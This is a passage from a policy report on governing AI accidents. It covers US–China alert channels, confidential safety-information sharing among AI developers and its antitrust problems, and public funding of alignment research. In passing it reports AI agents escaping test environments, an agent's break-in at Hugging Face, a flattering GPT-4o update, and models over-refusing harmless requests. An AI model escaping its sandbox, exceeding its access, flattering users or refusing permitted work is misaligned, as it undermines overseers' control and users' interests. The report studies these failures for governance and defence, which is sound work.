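| Recipient | The other government | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO | The other government, office not named |
| Questions and replies | Either side may request information | Prompt answers where practicable | Initial reply to the WHO within 24 hours | Not published |

### Malfunctions mistaken for attacks

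A warning is most valuable when the country receiving it might otherwise retaliate. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the US and China have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Ordinary faults have already caused false alarms in military systems. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

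An attack may be harder to rule out when an AI agent is doing real damage. If an American agent disrupted China's electricity grid, Chinese officials would see power cuts and hostile commands coming from American computers. The US government could say it was an accident, but it would probably say the same if the attack were deliberate.

Suppose Chinese officials initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and think the US would apologize 90% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack. An apology would lower their estimate of the probability of an attack only from 50% to 47%. A message that also included the passwords the agent stole and instructions for shutting it out would be stronger evidence, because an attacker would rarely give up that access. If the officials think the US would send such a message 90% of the time after an accident but only 10%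 of the time after an attack, their estimate would fall from 50% to 10%.

An alert is more believable if it reveals something a real attacker would want to hide. The duty in the 1971 agreement to disarm or destroy a stray weapon could have had a similar effect, since a country that intended to attack would have no reason to disable its own weapon. A government whose autonomous drone had crossed a border by mistake could give the other side the drone's position and let them shoot it down.

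Keeping people in charge of weapons may also help. On 20 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ruling out autonomy "for major military actions", which may be a narrower commitment. Human involvement could prevent automatic retaliation, but a person might still believe a false warning.

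Civilian emergency teams face a milder version of this problem. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Gomez and colleagues consider the technical coordination effective, but note that the networks that handle such emergencies are designed mainly to respond to attacks.

### Doubts about alert channels

Too many false alarms could lead officials to ignore the channel. Suppose a government examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are serious. A sensitive rule catches four of the five but also flags 5% of the others, so only 7% of its about 54 alerts are real. A stricter rule catches three and flags 1% of the others, so 23% of its about 13 alerts are real, but it misses two serious accidents instead of one. Separate levels for alerts and escalation make this choice easier, because a government can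 share an uncertain report without asking anyone to mobilise.

Governments may also worry that an alert will reveal secrets. A description of a failure can show what a model can do, how its developer monitors it and where its defences are weak. The sender can leave out much of this, because the recipient mainly needs to know what is under threat and how to protect it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. Withholding too much would make the alert less useful and, as the electricity grid example suggests, less convincing.

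The government being warned may not answer. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. Leaders may refuse to talk because they are angry or have not yet decided what to say. A channel between duty officers could avoid some of this if the officers were allowed to receive technical warnings without a political decision. Regular drills would show whether anyone answers at night or during a holiday.

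Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the channel would require only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could help them establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore also thought the channel was achievable, but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

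A government that admits to an accident could have the admission used against it in a wider dispute. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the US proposed the channel, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. In November the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips. China could reasonably fear that the US would use a report of a Chinese model's failure to justify more restrictions. The two governments could agree to keep alerts confidential and not to treat them as admissions of fault, much as aviation separates safety investigations from blame. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, and neither country is likely to give up the right to respond to a deliberate attack.

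A warning may come too late to stop an accident. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares within 15 minutes. Investigators still disagree about the cause. An alert between governments could not have stopped a failure that fast, which is why stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading. AI systems that can fail as quickly will need similar safeguards. A warning could still help other countries protect themselves if the failure continued, and a government could send it before fully understanding the cause.

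A slower accident may still go unreported if the company that discovers it does not tell its government. Harjani called the lack of private-sector involvement a key gap in the US proposal. In the example at the start, Beijing would receive no warning if the engineer's company spent the first two days consulting its lawyers.

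## Sharing safety information between AI companies

The company that develops an AI model is often the first to know when the model has failed, because the company holds the activity logs, the test results and the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after finding that the update made the chatbot too flattering. Users had also noticed the change, but only OpenAI could examine how it had trained the update. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had used a system for rolling models back worldwide.

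Outsiders have even less chance of noticing a failure during an internal test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that public incident databases do not track vulnerabilities or near misses. Other developers could use this information because they build similar models that may have the same weaknesses. A confidential exchange lets one company warn the others without telling the public.

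### How a confidential exchange works

Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent can escape from a test environment through a flaw in a tool that its competitors also use. The developer sends a short description of the flaw and the fix to an intermediary. The intermediary checks that the message is on an agreed subject, removes the company's name and forwards it to the other members, whose engineers look for the same flaw.

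Members need to agree on who may join. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it, so that none benefit without sharing. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A strict contribution rule could exclude a small company that has few incidents to report.

They also need to decide what to share. Under the same proposal, developers would tell one another about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but only governments would learn how a company trained its models. A report could describe what an agent did without revealing the model's architecture or training data.

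In an exchange with six members, a member that receives an anonymous warning knows it came from one of the other five. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending anonymous reports to competitors and named ones to government bodies that can keep them secure.

Finally, members need rules for passing on warnings. Cybersecurity teams use a colour code for this, called the Traffic Light Protocol. A red message is only for the individuals who receive it, while an amber one may go to colleagues and clients who need it. Green allows sharing within the wider professional community, and clear allows publication. If the developer marked its warning red, the other members could not tell the company that makes the faulty tool.

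### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
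| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, model autonomy |

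Eight of these nine examples mainly concern attacks or misuse. The other, model autonomy (a model's ability to act on its own), mainly concerns accidents and loss of control. The agreement can still cover other accidents, because a flaw may compromise a model's "intended functionality" without anyone exploiting it. The escape of OpenAI's models during a test would clearly qualify. A coding agent deleting one customer's database might not, because the Forum says the agreement is for key risks to national security and public safety.

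According to a brief the Forum published two days before the NIST workshop in May 2026, members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. These include model evaluations, safety research and incident planning.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. By May, the Forum had reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

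Neither account names a company that changed its practice or describes the warning that prompted it. There is no known, publicly documented case of an AI company changing what it did because a competitor privately warned it about an accident. The Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found, but it did not report what they did with the information. Confidentiality may be hiding successes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the Forum's claim.

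### Sharing, reporting and responding

At the NIST workshop, the Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. The last row of the table applies this distinction to the earlier example of an AI agent that disables a Portuguese hospital group's patient records.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |
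| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Participants | Companies, researchers and governments exchange information | A company notifies an authority | The company's own teams work with those affected |
| Hospital example | The developer tells competitors how its agent got in | The developer notifies the EU's AI Office | The developer stops the agent and the hospital restores its records |

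The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It argued in its brief that voluntary sharing is generally a better way to learn from near misses and other early warning signs, which often fall below legal reporting thresholds. Voluntary sharing could fill this large gap in the national laws, but only if companies choose to share.

Sharing information among developers also does little to help the victims of an accident. Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so it would not have learned from a warning sent only to members whose models had broken in.

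### The cybersecurity model

The Forum's exchange resembles the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) used in cybersecurity. American industries began setting these up after a presidential directive in 1998, and banking, electricity and healthcare all have one. When a bank detects a new kind of attack, it can send its centre the address of the attacking server. Analysts check the report and alert other members, who can block the server before it attacks them.

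AI accidents are harder to handle this way. A bank can block an address in minutes, but a developer that learns of a dangerous tendency in a competitor's model may need weeks of testing to find out whether its own model shares it.

It is also hard to measure how much harm such exchanges prevent, because when a warning works, the attack doesn't happen. The number of messages is a better measure of participation than of harm prevented. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the volume of threat data shared through a federal system, separate from the ISACs, had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One large contributor had stopped sending data. An exchange with six members could be at least as vulnerable to one of them losing interest.

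The US government has also planned a centre for AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan called on three federal bodies to set up an AI-ISAC to share information about security threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a cybersecurity official said talks were continuing and he did not know when the centre would be ready. In July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that advanced AI had found in other software (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). That group does not cover failures of the AI itself.

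### Antitrust law

Competitors who talk to each other risk breaking antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

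Warning other companies about a flaw in a testing tool should carry little antitrust risk, because it does not stop anyone from competing. The risk grows if the sender adds that it will delay its next model until everyone has fixed the flaw, since the others might treat this as an invitation to delay theirs. A good safety reason may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work.

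Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage companies from sharing safety information even when sharing it is lawful. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They later invited comments on possible new guidance until 21 May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

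*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security commentary by two lawyers who advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, describes how this uncertainty has limited discussion within the Forum. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Felstead suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models in their joint safety evaluation in 2025.

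Much of the evidence for this fear comes from AI companies and their employees, who would benefit from looser rules. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity, Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

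These critics are mainly concerned about companies agreeing to slow AI development, which would restrict competition much more than an accident warning. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement of that kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' own public statements. The case does not challenge the exchange of safety information, but it may make company lawyers warier of any contact with competitors.

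### Secrets and outsiders

A company may also worry that a warning will help its competitors catch up. Leaving out training methods reduces that risk but does not remove it, because safety information can also help competitors build more capable models, an effect called capability spillover. Kolt and colleagues give the example of advanced alignment techniques, which make a model behave as its developer intends. The Forum restricts how members use what they learn, but the company that shared the warning would find it hard to tell whether a competitor's engineers had followed the rules.

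The exchange also leaves out many developers. In August 2026, neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up or smaller company was a member of the Forum. The Future of Life Institute had earlier found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

No Chinese developer is a member. Admitting one would be awkward because some of the information members want to share is about Chinese companies copying American models. But an accident in China could harm people elsewhere, and an American company that kept a fix from Chinese competitors would leave that risk in place. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it had a 24-hour line to government agencies for certain risks, so a warning the US sent through the planned alert channel might reach the company through the Chinese government.

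A private exchange could also become an excuse for telling the public less. Members might argue that they had dealt with a failure responsibly while customers kept using the faulty product. This concern may grow if the largest companies take on more of their own oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight. Publishing how many warnings members sent each year, and how many led to a fix, would let outsiders judge the exchange without exposing company secrets.

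### Legal safe harbours

The most detailed proposal for protecting companies that share safety information is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information in good faith about listed AI risks. These risks include serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor or stop an AI system, so the bill would cover many of the worst accidents. It probably wouldn't cover a warning about a medical app that misses cancers.

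A company relying on the bill would have to prove that all but an insubstantial part of its purpose was safety. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The bill would not protect exchanges about prices or costs.

A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department. Congress could protect accident warnings without adopting this more controversial clause. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

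In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about joint slowdowns opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a law, but it does not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

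The US has tried both approaches in cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and 20 months later Congress turned this into a legal protection. That protection has become less certain, as Congress renewed the law in February 2026 only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A later bill proposed a further renewal.

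An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from European competition law or from lawsuits by victims of an accident. Kolt and colleagues suggest a separate safe harbour that would shield companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme.

### A neutral intermediary and a route to governments

The Forum already acts as an intermediary, but because the AI industry supports it, an independent organisation might find it easier to win the trust of smaller companies, as NASA has with the pilots who send it confidential reports. A central body also makes a larger exchange practical. Six companies that deal with one another directly need 15 separate relationships, and 20 companies need 190, but each company could instead have one agreement with the intermediary.

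*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because building new institutions takes longer. The Forum plans to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Extending this to China would raise further legal questions. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law.

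An intermediary could also pass serious cases to governments automatically. Members would agree in advance on the criteria, such as a developer being unsure whether it can control its model, so that a company could not delay an alert while it consulted its lawyers. The intermediary could immediately send the government a description of the danger and how to block it. To avoid discouraging companies from sharing, it could name the company only where the law already requires a report or officials need to contact the company.

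Companies would also need to know whether the government might publish the information they shared. In the hospital example, they would have to let the government pass the warning to Portugal, because an alert that stayed in Washington would not help the hospital.

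## Public funding of safety research

A warning about a flaw helps other developers only if somebody knows how to fix it, and often nobody does. Engineers still cannot reliably stop a model from exploiting loopholes in its instructions, or tell whether it will behave the same way outside a test. Arnold and Toner argued in 2021 that governments should pay for more of the research needed to solve such problems.

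### Why a worthwhile project may find no funder

Suppose a safety research project costs 10 and its published results are worth 3 to each of ten countries. The results are worth 30 in total, three times the cost, but a country that paid for the project alone would lose 7, so none would. Economists call such research a public good. Everyone can use it once it exists, so each country is tempted to let the others pay.

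Suppose a safety research project costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten countries, whether or not they help fund it. If all ten split the cost, each gains 2. Four countries would be enough, since each could pay 2.5 and still gain 0.5, while the other six would benefit without paying. Three would not be enough, because each would have to pay 3.33, more than the project is worth to it. The four have a reason to keep paying if the project would collapse if any one of them withdrew, but each would rather be one of the six, so talks can stall while countries wait for others to volunteer.

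If one country gains 12 instead of 3, it pays the whole cost of 10, keeps a net gain of 2 and gives the other nine countries 27 between them. A country with a large AI industry might be in this position. Some valuable research would still go unfunded. If a second project also cost 10 but was worth 6 to that country and 3 to each of the others, it would bring 33 in total, yet no country would pay for it alone.

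Companies fund safety research for the same reason the large country does. A coding agent that never deletes customers' files is easier to sell, so its developer may gain more from the research than the 10 it costs and pay for all of it. If the developer would gain only 8, a government could get the project done by contributing slightly more than 2, but the company has an incentive to claim it needs the full 10. Companies have the least reason to pay for research on failures that mainly hurt outsiders.

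The example assumes that governments can estimate what research is worth before anyone has done it, which is rarely possible. It also assumes that the results are published, since other countries gain little from results that a company keeps secret.

### The Alignment Project

The largest public attempt to pool money across borders is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

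By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the first projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). One of them, the nonprofit LawZero, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read.

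Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing, advice from the institute's staff and, for commercial ideas, venture capital. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that computing credits of up to £5 million were on offer.

Not all of this money is public. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists government bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia among the funders, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas developed outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI's contribution makes the fund larger, but it leaves a government institute that tests OpenAI's models partly reliant on the company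 for its grants programme.

In February the institute promised a second round in the summer. It has since said on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Other governments, donors and companies

Other governments' programmes are hard to compare because they pay for different things. Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, which covers more than research grants. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, announced $10.9 million in awards for "safe learning-enabled systems". Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024, but the centre also works on privacy technology.

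The European Commission sought contractors in 2025 for about €9 million of work on assessing the risks of general-purpose models. That money helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act, while the EU's general research programme separately funds projects on trustworthy AI. Japan supports a centre at its National Institute of Informatics that both builds language models and studies their reliability. China's National Natural Science Foundation has a programme on explainable and generalisable AI, which includes work that would make AI more powerful as well as easier to understand. Because these budgets cover such different work, adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

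Philanthropy now funds safety research on a larger scale. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that researchers from the UK institute and the research group Timaeus had founded a month earlier. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, the whole Alignment Project comes to about $36 million, less than a quarter as much.

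The two funders also worked at different speeds. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from first conversation to confirmed grant at six weeks. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to its first awards, though it was comparing hundreds of proposals from people it did not necessarily know.

Smaller sums come from many sources. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million.

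The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of them. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is now finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides that programme into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. Only the last is safety research in the sense used here, and Zaremba gives no separate figure for it.

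Much of this money depends on the financial success of the AI industry, which it is meant to make safer. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, as Anthropic has since done. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, through a $36 million grant.

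Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how safety funding would fare if leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI-generated estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash and thought the true figure might be higher. In a crash, donors might cut their grants just as struggling companies were cutting their own safety teams. Government budgets are less directly exposed to falling share prices, which is an argument for public funding even when private donors are generous.

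Companies' spending on their own safety research is the hardest to establish, because they don't publish comparable accounts. Their pledges are a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team less than a year later.

### How much AI research is about safety?

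The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety made up 2% of AI research, or about 30,000 articles, from 2017 to 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds that safety's share of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

These estimates cover different sets of papers, so they don't show that safety's share of all AI research has quadrupled since 2022. The first covers a huge range of academic articles, and the second covers only papers that selective conferences accepted. The software that decided which papers counted also differed. The Observatory, a data project at CSET, explains in *How we define AI safety* that it had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed. Its definition is very broad, so its total includes work on gender bias and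 algorithmic fairness.

Safety's share of research can vary several-fold depending on which topics count as "safety". Suppose that out of 1,000 papers, 20 concern loss of control, 30 concern other malfunctions and 50 concern fairness. Safety's share is 2% if only loss of control counts, 5% if other malfunctions also count and 10% if fairness does too. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* calls the term "a fuzzy catch-all".

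Counting papers also misses unpublished company research, and it gives a student's short paper the same weight as a project with millions of dollars of computing. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their products. A government that promises to spend a fixed share of its AI budget on safety can therefore meet its target by relabelling existing projects.

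### When a safety score measures something else

Test scores, like labels, can be a poor guide to whether a project has made models safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can do better on a safety test because they have become more capable. Safetywashing means presenting such ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first took the results of dozens of language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the combination of results on which the models differed most. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. The researchers then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and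 −100% means the opposite order. Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
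| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A developer could improve its results on the first three tests just by training a bigger model. The qualities they measure still matter, since a model with fewer misconceptions may cause fewer accidents, but companies will probably pay for them anyway. Public money is likely to add more where ordinary progress doesn't help or makes things worse, as with sycophancy. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update suggests that commercial pressure corrects some of these problems, but only after users have encountered them.

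The choice of metric matters as much as the topic. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways. The calibration error in the table was largely separate from accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The Brier score can still help compare two methods on the same model, but across models a better score mostly reflects more correct answers.

Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked rankings on other tests of the same trait, but for privacy and unsafe behaviour the more capable models did worse. In one popular bias test, models are told only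 that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and scores on this test tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues also found that models good at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too. A funder that rewarded only the refusal of harmful requests could end up paying for less useful models.

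*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The test's main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested scored, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

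A funder can guard against capability research being relabelled as safety research by comparing models of similar ability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 70 but also makes it more capable, and other models of that capability average 68. The model then scores only 2 points higher than its increased capability would predict. Small samples can make such comparisons misleading. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models.

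### Ways to spend the money

Grants pay researchers for specific projects they would not otherwise do. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. According to the institute's *Grants*, it normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers if a project makes no progress, but a small nonprofit may not have the cash to pay its staff in the meantime. Milestones also suit predictable work better than risky ideas.

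Grants of computing time let researchers run experiments that a university could not afford, but they don't cover salaries, and credits from a company usually work only on that company's service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's platform for research on models whose weights are public. Such grants can produce useful work, but they steer researchers towards questions they can study on that platform.

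A prize costs the sponsor little unless someone succeeds, and anyone can try, but it is hard to define success in advance. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, hoping to find early signs of dangerous trends. The judges awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prize. Researchers at Google then tried the winning tasks on a larger model and found that performance on most of them started to improve again. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid for months.

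Government laboratories give states lasting expertise and access to models that outsiders lack. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. But a laboratory can lose its best people quickly. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team helped found Resolution, and the institute's plans for the year no longer included the second round of the Alignment Project.

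Governments could instead promise to buy a safety tool that does not yet exist, at a fixed price, if someone makes one that meets a specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A vaccine's effect on infections is measurable, but AI safety has few tests that good. For example, a monitoring program that always answers "unsafe" would score above 0.65 on R-Judge, so a government that had promised to buy any program above that score would have to buy it.

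Governments could fund safety research through a levy on AI developers. If every developer must pay, none can leave the cost to its competitors. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of spending on AI computing would raise $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's funding. A country that imposed a levy alone might drive some of that spending abroad. Companies could also pass the cost on to customers or argue that they had already paid for safety.

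A levy may also fail to produce the work it is meant to fund. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after a court ruling. By then the fund held more than $30 billion, but the government had not built the store.

### When safety research makes AI more powerful

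Capability spillover is a more serious problem than relabelling, because the research may really improve safety and still add to the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as research on making AI follow human wishes, and it helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Ren and colleagues describe a similar spillover from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that surpass them. Some of its methods are now used to make models better at mathematics.

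One of the Alignment Project's grants carries this risk. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. The physicists will also examine whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance.

A project with spillover can still be a good investment. In the earlier example, suppose faster AI development reduces the project's benefit to each of the ten countries by 1. The project is still worth 2 to each, or 20 in total, twice its cost. If the reduction is 2.5 per country, the total benefit falls to 5, half the project's cost. Developers may also respond to safer methods by moving faster, even if the methods add nothing to capability.

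Funders could review sensitive results before publication and favour work that is unlikely to make models more powerful, such as better ways to detect failures. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, subject to such a review. Withholding a result reduces spillover but also keeps the result from countries that would have benefited.

### Public money in place of company money

A government grant can replace a company's own spending on safety research instead of adding to it, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on a safety project without a grant, and a government gives it $6 million. If the company then cuts its own contribution to $4 million, taxpayers have paid $6 million and the amount of research has not changed. If the company would have spent only $4 million without the grant and still spends that much, the grant adds $6 million to the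 project.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether public research funding displaces companies' own research spending. The economist Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that grants from an American programme for small businesses replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen later found that, across wealthy countries, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5% to 6%. Neither result concerns AI, and a company whose products depend on a problem being solved may behave differently from one that can ignore it.

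The Challenge Fund asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" and does not accept companies as applicants. Both rules help keep public money from replacing private funding, though applicants have an incentive to say they need the money. Crowding out can also happen indirectly, if a company closes a research team because academics now do similar work at public expense. Governments could reduce that risk by requiring developers to maintain a minimum level of safety work, or by funding research that companies have little reason to do.

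### People, models and automated research

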